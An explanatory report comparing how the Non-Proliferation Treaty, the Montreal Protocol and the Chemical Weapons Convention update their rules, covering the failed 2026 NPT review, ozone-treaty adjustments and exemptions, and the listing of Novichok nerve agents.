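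Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made the objectors object openly. He chose not to, saying he wanted to remain neutral, so no state formally blocked it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, since each of the last three deadlocks came from a single regional dispute. Avoiding that focus might have helped, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that even without the dispute over Iran, another could have prevented agreement on the text. Elbahtimy found that by the last day many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the weakened draft passed.

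The conference did adopt a report on its own proceedings, a formula for sharing costs and a timetable. The next review will take place in New York in 2031, after preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030. A Dutch proposal to hold the review a year earlier lacked consensus, according to the United Nations' transcript of the conference's last morning, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026).

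On the final afternoon, the United States proposed saving the paragraphs on better reviews by adopting them as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia opposed it and China objected to taking one part out of the package. A working group set up in 2022 had already discussed how to improve the reviews, and the last preparatory meeting before the conference had also failed to adopt a decision on this. The consensus rule therefore allowed objecting states to block reform of the review process itself.

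### Technical updates outside the treaty

While the review conferences struggled, other bodies brought the treaty's inspections and export controls up to date. Under Article III, each non-nuclear state must accept safeguards (inspections and accounting for nuclear material) "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated" with the IAEA. Because the treaty leaves inspection methods to these agreements, the IAEA could develop stronger methods and offer them to states in new agreements.

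After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT party. The existing inspection agreements worked well for checking nuclear material that a government had declared, but were much less useful for finding material it had hidden. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state could sign with the agency. A state with a protocol in force must give inspectors more information, for example about uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work.

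The stronger inspections required no amendment to the NPT, but each state had to agree to its own protocol. According to the 2010 final document, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), 102 states were applying one 13 years after the Board approved the model. The document confirmed that states may choose whether to conclude a protocol, but that it is legally binding once in force. A government with something to hide can therefore decline the stronger inspections without breaching the NPT. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

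Exporting countries update the NPT's export rules outside the treaty. Article III forbids parties to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, unless the material comes under safeguards. The article doesn't list the equipment, so exporting countries drew up their own lists, first in the Zangger Committee and later in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and have added items as enrichment technology changed. They agree on the lists among themselves and apply them through national law, so neither the buyers nor the other NPT parties have to consent.

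The suppliers can also make exceptions without the other parties' consent. In 1995 the NPT parties agreed that new supply arrangements should require inspections of all the buyer's nuclear activities. The United States began seeking an exception for India in 2005, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted it in 2008, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. The 1995 principle was only a political commitment, so the other parties had no legal means of blocking the exception.

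### What a failed review costs

After the 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the treaty's legal obligations remained. Non-nuclear states are still forbidden to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors continue to work under agreements that do not depend on a successful review. Wan (2026) argues in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that an outcome document would not have solved the main nuclear problems anyway.

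The parties did lose a chance to update their shared understanding of the treaty. For example, they adopted no common position on AI in nuclear command, although many had wanted to address the risks. The draft would also have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Those commitments did not lapse, but they are political promises, which become easier to ignore when governments stop repeating them.

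Elbahtimy argues that failed reviews matter because a treaty's strength also depends on its political authority and on governments' willingness to invest in it. There is some evidence that governments have grown impatient. In 2017, two years after the first of the three failures, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear-armed states has joined. It is harder to show that the failed reviews have made nuclear weapons spread. No party has left since North Korea, and wars and growing arsenals are probably more important reasons for governments to doubt the treaty.

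Adopting the final draft could have done harm too. The draft called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control, whereas Article VI already requires negotiations in good faith. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026) criticised the nuclear-weapon states for refusing to repeat language already in the treaty. If the parties had adopted the draft by consensus, those states could have cited it as the agreed interpretation of their duty to disarm.

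## The Montreal Protocol: binding adjustments without ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Unlike the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who have never amended it, the protocol's 198 parties have changed its limits in seven rounds since 1990. Each change took effect without any state having to ratify it.

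The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The 1987 agreement covered only five CFCs and three halons, which are used to put out fires, and required developed countries to cut their CFC use by just half by the end of the 1990s. Since then the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty's meetings.

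### How a proposal becomes binding

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the adjustment procedure. Under Article 6, the parties must assess the protocol's limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts, and any adjustment must be based on these assessments. The secretariat then sends the proposed adjustment to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

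At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt an adjustment by a vote of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every party of the result. Six months after this notification, the adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it. The treaty allows no reservations, so a party that cannot accept an adjustment can only leave the treaty, which takes a year's notice.

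The double majority prevents either group from imposing a proposal on the other. Suppose 110 developing countries and 40 others vote on a proposal. If every developing country and 20 of the others support it, the proposal has 130 votes out of 150 but still fails, because 20 out of 40 is not a majority.

The original 1987 voting rule instead protected the largest users of the controlled chemicals. It required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of these chemicals (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The United States and western Europe used so much that together they could have blocked a proposal. The parties replaced this test with the double majority in the London Amendment of 1990 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993). They had to use the slower amendment procedure, which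 requires ratification, because an adjustment cannot change the rules for making adjustments. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 did not change the voting rule.

The parties have never used the vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) reports that when they struggled to fill a committee that year, the treaty's executive secretary, Megumi Seki, hoped to avoid a ballot because it would have been the first under the Protocol. All seven rounds of adjustments therefore passed by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still have helped the parties agree, since a government that held out alone knew the others could outvote it. Russia and Iran cannot be outvoted when they object to a text at the biological weapons talks.

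Parties can adjust how much a substance counts towards a limit, as well as the limit itself. The treaty gives each substance an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage it does with that of CFC-11. One tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes, and one tonne of halon-1301 as ten. A country's limit applies to the weighted total for a group of substances, so it can choose which of them to cut first. If scientists find that a substance is more harmful than they thought, the parties can raise its weight, and the same limit then allows less of it.

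The parties can also use the procedure to relax a limit, with the same majority needed to tighten one. The 1987 text made an exception for the cut to 50 per cent of 1986 levels. That cut was to apply "unless the Parties decide otherwise", and cancelling it would have taken a two-thirds majority representing at least two thirds of consumption. Further cuts needed the support of countries with only half of consumption, so tightening was easier than abandoning the planned cut. This protection ended in 1990, when the parties replaced the step with a faster schedule.

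### The CFC schedule, adjusted twice

The table gives the CFC limits for developed countries under the original treaty and after the adjustments of 1990 and 1992, as percentages of each country's consumption in 1986. Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports.

| Year | 1987 treaty | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
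| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A country that consumed 100 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could have consumed a total of 485 tonnes between 1994 and 2000 under the original treaty, 245 tonnes after the first adjustment and 50 tonnes after the second, apart from any exemptions. In just over two years, the parties cut the permitted total by about nine tenths.

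The 1990 adjustment loosened the limits in some early years in return for much deeper cuts later. It removed a 20 per cent cut due in July 1993 and set the first reduction for 1995. The parties also agreed to meet again in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", according to the text in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They had in effect scheduled the next tightening before they knew how much the science would support.

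The India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* describes how reports that the ozone layer was thinning faster than before then added urgency. The parties still had to bargain over the numbers. One version in a draft from the Ozone Secretariat would have kept the 1995 limit at 50 per cent, and a later draft still had the 25 per cent figure for 1994 in brackets. The final text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1992), moved the complete phase-out from 2000 to 1996.

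Developing countries could delay their compliance by ten years. This gave them time to adopt substitutes that richer countries had already tested, but it also allowed their CFC use to grow. Their CFC limit reached zero in 2010.

At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties used both the fast adjustment procedure and the slower amendment procedure. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. The London Amendment, which added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, did not take effect until 10 August 1992, and then only for the states that had ratified it.

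### Later rounds, and one relaxation

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage the ozone layer, but much less. The most common, HCFC-22, does about one eighteenth as much damage per tonne as CFC-11. The parties added HCFCs to the list of controlled substances by amendment in 1992, with a slow phase-out schedule that gave industry time to find better substitutes.

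In 2007 the parties brought forward the schedule for phasing out HCFCs. Developing countries had been due to freeze their use in 2016 and end it in 2040. The adjustment moved the freeze to 2013 and required cuts from the baseline of 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025, with nearly all use ending in 2030. Until 2040 these countries may still use an average of 2.5 per cent of the baseline a year, mainly to service old cooling equipment. The change for developed countries was smaller. Their limit for 2010 fell from 35 to 25 per cent of the baseline, and the date for ending nearly all use remained 2020.

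The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the other rounds as 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2018. The first two included controls on methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. In 1995 the parties scheduled a 50 per cent cut in developed countries for 2005. In 1997 they moved that cut to 2001 and set a complete phase-out for 2005. The CFC rules still allowed factories in developed countries to produce CFCs for developing countries. The 1999 adjustment reduced this production in steps, to zero in 2010.

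In 2018 the parties relaxed a rule on HCFCs. The original rule allowed developed countries to consume up to 0.5 per cent of their baseline between 2020 and 2030, but only to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties added three uses: servicing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. They did not raise the 0.5 per cent limit, so the new uses had to share the old allowance. This shows how to correct an overly strict rule without giving up much of its protection.

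### Where the fast procedure stops

An adjustment can change the size and timing of limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, but adding a chemical requires an amendment. The parties have also used amendments to create new kinds of obligation, such as import and export licensing in 1997 and controls on HCFC production in 1999.

The 1987 text was less clear about new chemicals. It required decisions about them to follow the ordinary amendment procedure, but also said that they would "become effective" after a two-thirds vote. The current text no longer includes that provision. Governments had agreed that they could be outvoted on eight chemicals, but were apparently unwilling to extend this to any chemical that a later meeting might name.

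Whether a substance was in the original Protocol or added by amendment also determines which parties must follow later adjustments. In 1992 the parties brought forward the phase-out of carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent added by the London Amendment. This adjustment bound only the parties to the London Amendment, while the changes to the original CFC limits bound all parties to the Protocol.

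The parties could not control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by adjustment, so they had to take the slower route of amending the protocol. Companies had adopted HFCs to replace HCFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. It requires most developed countries to cut HFCs to 60 per cent of their baseline from 2024 and 15 per cent from 2036. Developing countries have later dates, and some need not freeze their use until 2028.

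Nearly ten years after the Kigali Amendment was adopted, 173 parties had ratified it. The other 25 had no HFC limits under the treaty, and many delegates at a July 2026 meeting in Bangkok privately doubted that all 25 would ratify soon. Amendments, which need ratification, can eventually work almost as well as adjustments, which don't, since 197 parties have ratified each of the earlier amendments. But until a country ratifies, its companies can keep expanding their use of the newly controlled chemical.

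Once the Kigali Amendment is ratified, the parties can use the fast procedure again. The amendment, as published in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024), allows them to adjust the HFC limits and the figures for how strongly each gas warms the climate without another round of ratification.

Nitrous oxide comes largely from farming, especially from fertiliser. At the Bangkok meeting, Lesotho described it as the last ozone-depleting substance that the treaty does not control. Lesotho asked only for a scientific and technical assessment by the treaty's experts, not for a limit, and it withdrew the request because the African countries needed to discuss it further among themselves.

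Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia and five other countries, opposed the request for evidence on nitrous oxide, arguing that governments were already busy with the Kigali Amendment and that developing countries depended on farming. Russia denied that nitrous oxide had any connection with atmospheric ozone, although scientists have known since the 1970s that it destroys ozone. Switzerland, the European Union, Britain and South Africa welcomed future discussion, and Lesotho hoped to bring the proposal back. The dispute suggests that opponents of a new control can find it easiest to resist when evidence is first requested, because governments may find it harder to justify inaction once experts have described a problem.

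### The experts

The Montreal Protocol required expert panels from the start, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention's members have spent years designing a science body. The protocol has three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how more ultraviolet light would affect people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises on which substitutes work, what they cost and how quickly users could adopt them.

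The technology and economics panel is the largest and busiest of the three, and matters most for setting dates. It has 19 members and draws on more than 150 volunteer experts, who work in five committees covering fire suppression, foams, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and cooling. Many come from companies that make or use the chemicals, and others from universities and governments. An engineer at a refrigerator manufacturer may know better than any official how soon a substitute will be ready, but the manufacturer may also stand to gain from a later deadline or a ban on a rival's product.

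The parties deal with this mainly through disclosure. Under terms of reference they adopted in 2012, governments nominate experts, but the experts serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from a government or company. They must declare relevant interests every year, including financial ones, and an expert with a conflict may have to stand aside from part of the work. The rules allow experts from industry because the panel would lose much of its practical knowledge without them. Each committee also has many experts, which makes it more likely that somebody will challenge a claim that suits one company.

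These rules deal better with the interests of individuals than with those of the panel itself. When the parties asked for options on reorganising the panel's work, it consulted its own committees about whether they should be restructured. In Bangkok, the United States asked a question about this, and the panel admitted that the answers might have been biased. Australia wanted to end the practice of senior experts serving on the panel and one of its committees at the same time.

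Money also affects who can serve. The secretariat pays travel costs for experts from developing countries, but others must usually find their own funding. Many members have served for well over a decade and may leave soon. The panel has asked governments to help it find successors who are better balanced by region, age and sex.

The panel advises governments, which make the decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the roles in the same way, with members updating lists of chemicals with help from scientists. But in the ozone treaty, the experts can strongly influence a decision just by showing that a substitute is available, because governments then have less reason to resist an earlier date.

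### Exemptions that run out

The CFC limit of zero has an exception for uses that the parties agree are essential. Asthma inhalers were the most important of these uses, since patients needed them and the first alternatives did not suit every drug. The limit on methyl bromide has a similar exception for "critical uses", such as treating soil before planting strawberries where other methods do not work.

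A country that wants an exemption must request a specific quantity and explain why it has no workable alternative. The experts examine the request and recommend an amount, and the parties decide. The exemption covers only a set period, often a single year, so the country must make its case again when it ends. If the parties cannot agree on a renewal, the ban applies. CITES, the treaty on wildlife trade, similarly uses trade quotas that expire.

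American requests for methyl bromide shrank over time. The parties allowed the United States about 9,500 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, the first year of the phase-out, but only about 235 tonnes in 2016. It has not asked for a critical-use exemption for farming since. Growers had to keep showing that substitutes would not work, while companies kept improving those substitutes.

Methyl bromide also has an exemption that needs no renewal, which covers pest treatment of goods for quarantine and before shipment. The technology and economics panel reported in 2026 that emissions from these uses continued "unabated", even though effective and safer alternatives existed, and that the amount of the gas in the atmosphere had stopped falling. New Zealand and China had sharply reduced their consumption over the previous decade, while India and Pakistan had increased theirs considerably. The comparison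 with exemptions that must be renewed is imperfect, because importing countries may require a treatment to keep out a particular pest, and quarantine has fewer alternatives than other uses. Even so, the permanent exemption gives users much less reason to look for alternatives.

An expiring exemption can also let the parties respond if a ban proves too strict. Aircraft still rely on halon-1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. Developed countries stopped producing it for ordinary uses in 1994, and airlines have depended on recycled supplies since. The panel expects these supplies to run out between 2031 and 2039, but aircraft now in production will need halon for at least 50 years. Governments may therefore have to request essential-use exemptions for new production. The treaty allows this without an amendment or an adjustment.

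### Consent given in advance

A government that loses a vote on an adjustment has consented to it only by ratifying the procedure earlier. Its parliament may have approved the treaty in 1988, when the final CFC limit was 50 per cent, and found two years later that the limit would fall to zero. This raises the question of who makes domestic law. In the European Community, the amendment agreed at the London meeting required approval but the adjustments did not, according to CORDIS's *Montreal Protocol amendment increases CFC/halon controls*.

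The best-known court case on the subject, *NRDC v. EPA*, arose from a methyl bromide exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency had allowed too much new production for 2005. It wanted the court to enforce a decision by the treaty's parties that users should draw on existing stocks. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused, holding that such decisions were political commitments between governments, not law that American courts could enforce. The judges reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress might have given its law-making power to an international body, which could violate the Constitution.

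The case concerned decisions taken at meetings under the exemption clause. Adjustments have a firmer basis because the treaty expressly makes them binding on all parties, and the court did not rule that they lacked force. Congress had also told the agency, in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, to speed up the American phase-out whenever the parties adopted a faster schedule. An American company's duty to obey the tighter limit therefore comes from American law.

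Congress's instruction applies only when the parties tighten a limit. If they relaxed one, the agency would not automatically have to relax its rules, and the treaty lets any party keep stricter controls. A country can thus accept fast tightening from abroad while its legislature controls any loosening.

The objection about consent is still serious, but the treaty limits how much a state can lose. A parliament that ratified it in 1988 knew which eight chemicals were on the list and that the worst outcome for their producers was a limit of zero. Governments would probably have been much less willing to accept binding adjustments if a majority could also add chemicals vital to their economies.

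### How much credit the procedure deserves

The procedure may have mattered less than the conditions in which the parties used it. By the early 1990s, chemical companies had substitutes for many uses of CFCs. *Chemical Week*'s report *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters* noted that the phaseout dates agreed in 1992 matched plans that the United States and European governments had announced earlier that year. The adjustment brought the treaty into line with the leading producers' existing decisions to stop.

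Developing countries also receive money from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990 to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals and equipment. Article 5 states that these countries' ability to comply will depend on this funding and on access to technology. If the support falls short, a developing country can report that it is unable to meet a limit, and the parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings until they have considered the problem at their next meeting. An adjustment still legally binds these countries, but they have a recognised excuse for missing a limit if donors do not pay.

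Trade rules gave countries a reason to join and stay. The original treaty required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of its entry into force. From 1993 it also barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-parties. Other members could still export to non-parties, but could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. A country that left to avoid an adjustment would have lost much of its legal trade in the chemicals it wanted to keep using. The parties can also restrict trade with a member that breaks the rules. They first did so in November 2025, when they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea.

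These conditions explain much, but not everything. Methyl bromide is still used in quarantine, where no limit applies, even though substitutes exist. The limit on halons has not produced a working substitute for aircraft cargo holds in more than thirty years. A binding deadline seems to work best when a substitute is within reach and companies need a reason to finish developing it or start buying it.

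The adjustment procedure also made national phase-out plans more secure. A government that phased out CFCs alone would have worried about competitors in countries that still allowed them. Once the parties had adopted the same dates as an adjustment, every developed country had to follow them, and no producer could hope to gain from a parliament's delay in ratifying them. If the parties had relied on amendments, they would probably still have phased out CFCs, but later and with more countries outside the rules for several years.

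### The Kigali meeting of November 2026

The parties met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, ten years after they adopted the HFC amendment there. They took 22 decisions, and the main outcomes reported by the Ozone Secretariat included no adjustments.

The hardest negotiation was over money and lasted into the early hours of Saturday. The parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, but only $360 million of this was new, and the rest came from unspent funds. In May the technology and economics panel had estimated that the fund needed $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). Donor governments had argued that the estimate was unrealistic because it used maximum permitted consumption instead of actual consumption, and that the fund had not spent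 all its money in earlier years. The Secretariat considers the final sum adequate. If it proves too small, developing countries may invoke the treaty's provisions on insufficient support just as their HCFC phase-out falls due in 2030.

The parties also restructured the technology and economics panel's committee on medical and chemical uses. They allowed the panel's committees on foams and methyl bromide to report every two years, unless the parties need reports more often. To save money, they will try holding the 2027 working-group meeting over four days instead of five.

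Scientists had found more HFC-23, an especially powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than governments' reports could explain. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, which might help show where the unreported gas comes from, or on stronger licensing to prevent illegal trade.

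## The Chemical Weapons Convention: updating a list with scientific advice

Adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which governments must ratify, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can add one to its lists without ratification. A single objection can delay such an addition but not stop it. Governments could accept this procedure because the lists mainly determine which chemicals a state must declare and international inspectors may check, not what counts as a chemical weapon.

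The convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. The lists first changed in June 2020, after an unlisted nerve agent had killed a woman in England.

### A broad ban and three schedules

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty has a general-purpose criterion. Article II, in the text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, because water companies and factories need it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to hurt people. OPCW investigators reported that chlorine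 was used this way in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018.

The second layer consists of three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin, that have few or no uses except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some peaceful uses, usually in smaller quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Each schedule also lists precursors.

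The strictest duties apply to Schedule 1. A government must describe any facility that makes these chemicals, accept inspections and declare each year's planned work in advance. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, note an exception for laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. States may not use Schedule 1 chemicals for ordinary industrial purposes, so listing a useful chemical there by mistake would do real harm.

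An outdated schedule therefore leaves a gap in verification. Before 2020, a defence laboratory that made a small amount of an unlisted nerve agent and said it was for testing gas masks would have had no duty to declare the chemical or admit routine inspectors. Making the agent for an assassination was already illegal, but other governments were less likely to find out.

### Ninety days to object

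Article XV provides two ways of changing the treaty. An ordinary amendment requires a special conference, the votes of a majority of all parties with none against, and ratification by every state that voted for it. All changes to the schedules go through a simpler procedure, as do technical and administrative changes to most other parts of the annexes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out the steps:

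1. Any party may send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
4. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. It tries for consensus but can adopt the proposal by two thirds of those present and voting.
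5. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference sets another period. No party can opt out.

An objection therefore only moves the decision to a larger body. A party can also keep a proposal under consideration by objecting when the Council recommends rejecting it. If nobody objects to a recommended change, it can take effect in about 360 days.

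The parties can also use the procedure to relax a rule, as they did in 1999. The treaty required 30 days' notice before any Schedule 1 chemical crossed a border, which delayed tiny shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need for testing seafood. For medical and diagnostic transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, governments now have to give notice only by the time of the transfer.

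### From Salisbury to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018, somebody used a nerve agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. The attack also poisoned his daughter and two police officers. In nearby Amesbury that June, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison, and she died on 8 July. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement and denies ever having researched or produced Novichoks.

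States took more than seven months to make a formal proposal, partly because of confusion about the rules. In April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the incident might call for the Article XV procedure, and Russia wanted the Director-General to draft a change. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) says that those asking for a change did not fully appreciate that only a state party can start the process. Kelle worked at the OPCW at the time.

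The United States, Canada and the Netherlands finally proposed adding two broad families of Novichoks. Kelle estimates that these families include about 300 billion possible molecules, even without counting some ring-shaped variants. Six weeks later Russia proposed five groups of its own. The first two covered only seven chemicals from the same families. Another group consisted of carbamates, a different type of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons.

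The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. The Council then voted against the Russian package, largely because the Director-General had found that the fifth group did not meet the treaty's criteria for Schedule 1. Russia objected to the first recommendation and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the Conference.

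| Date | Event | Days since the Salisbury attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 16 October 2018 | United States, Canada and the Netherlands submit their proposal | 226 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia submits its proposal | 270 |
| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends the joint proposal | 316 |
| 25 February 2019 | Council rejects the Russian proposal | 358 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 401 |
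| 24 September 2019 | Russia submits a modified proposal without the fifth group | 569 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts both proposals | 633 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies the parties | 646 |
| 7 June 2020 | Changes take effect for all parties | 826 |

Most of these dates come from the two decisions the Conference adopted, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and from guidance that the OPCW (2020) sent to governments. The joint proposal took 407 days to adopt and 600 to take effect. Russia objected to it 85 days into the 90-day period. Without an objection, the proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months.

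National law took longer to change. The United States published its rule adding the new entries, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), in the Federal Register in January 2021, seven months after the treaty's deadline. The changes came into force for Canada only on 5 February 2021 (Government of Canada, 2021).

### Why rivals agreed

In 2019 the parties were bitterly divided over chemical attacks in Syria and could not agree on the OPCW's budget. But when the chair put the two schedule proposals to the Conference, no delegation asked to speak. According to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), the chair adopted both with one strike of the gavel, and the delegates applauded.

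One reason is that no country had to admit anything. Both proposals covered the chemical used in Salisbury, and the OPCW's official texts identified the new entries by chemical structure and did not call them Novichoks. Russia could support listing the agent while still denying that it had made or used it. It could also point to its success in listing chemicals that the United States had once studied.

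The treaty's written criteria helped narrow the dispute. A chemical belongs in Schedule 1 if it has little or no peaceful use and either has been developed or used as a weapon by states or has a high potential for such use. The Director-General's evaluation gave governments a technical reason to refuse the fifth Russian group without rejecting the other four. Russia first tried to merge its list with the joint proposal. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) reports that Russia dropped the fifth group when the sponsors refused, and that the United States and Britain publicly welcomed the revision.

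Russia probably also expected to lose a vote. In June 2018 a majority had voted, despite Russia's opposition, to give the OPCW power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. By compromising, Russia got four of its five groups onto the list, whereas a vote might have left it with none.

Finally, listing the agents placed little burden on the parties. The agents had no known peaceful uses, so no large industry had a reason to lobby against the change. States did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the Shikhany institute, where Soviet scientists reportedly first developed Novichoks. If Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it would have nothing to declare there.

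### Experts who advise but cannot propose

A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 members helps the Director-General advise governments on relevant science and technology. Under the treaty, the Director-General appoints the members for their expertise, in consultation with the parties, and they serve as individuals. Because one official makes the appointments, the OPCW avoids the disputes over choosing experts that have delayed the proposed science body for biological weapons. The Board cannot propose changes to the schedules or vote on them.

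The Director-General can also set up temporary working groups that bring in outside specialists. Earlier groups covered subjects such as verification and toxins, and one on education led to a second permanent advisory board, according to *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024).

A working group on AI, with 15 members from 14 countries, had a one-year mandate in 2025. Its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026, about 20 months after the Director-General announced the group. The group found that AI tools for planning how to make chemicals could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic ones. Automated or remotely controlled laboratories could also change the signs that inspectors traditionally look for, since a weapons programme might need fewer skilled chemists.

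Two of the group's 16 recommendations concern the problem of outdated lists. The first is that the OPCW explore using AI to study chemicals related to known warfare agents and to look for production routes that avoid controlled ingredients, which might reveal a gap before somebody exploits it. The second is to create a list of warning signs, such as unusual queries on commercial chemistry platforms, that national authorities could watch for even when no scheduled chemical is involved. None of the recommendations would change the schedules themselves. The members concluded that no single assessment could be enough given how fast AI is advancing, and asked for monitoring to continue after their mandate ended.

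Governments have followed the Board's advice fairly readily when it concerned technical work or further study. In 2018 the Board recommended that governments consider adding new nerve agents to the schedules, and that laboratories receive the data needed to identify them. Governments changed the schedules, and the OPCW added validated data on some of the new entries to its reference database. The AI group was formed after the Board recommended, in both 2018 and 2023, continuing to assess the technology.

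The Board had less influence on a dispute about policing. Some governments wanted to keep the option of knocking people out with chemicals that act on the brain, for example during a siege. The treaty allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not define the term. The Board advised in 2003 that a compound with a sufficient safety margin was unlikely to exist, and warned in 2008 that drug research was producing many more chemicals of this kind. The parties were still debating this in 2019. In December 2021, 18 years after the Board's first warning, they voted that spraying such chemicals as an aerosol was inconsistent with law enforcement.

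### Twenty-three years without a change

The procedure could hardly have delayed the Novichok listing before October 2018, because no party had proposed it. The long gap before 2020 is therefore weak evidence that the procedure is too rigid. Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s and left them out of the negotiations. When the Board examined the subject in 2011, it found no information confirming the claims about them. Once states made a proposal, they adopted it in little over a year, despite a serious political conflict.

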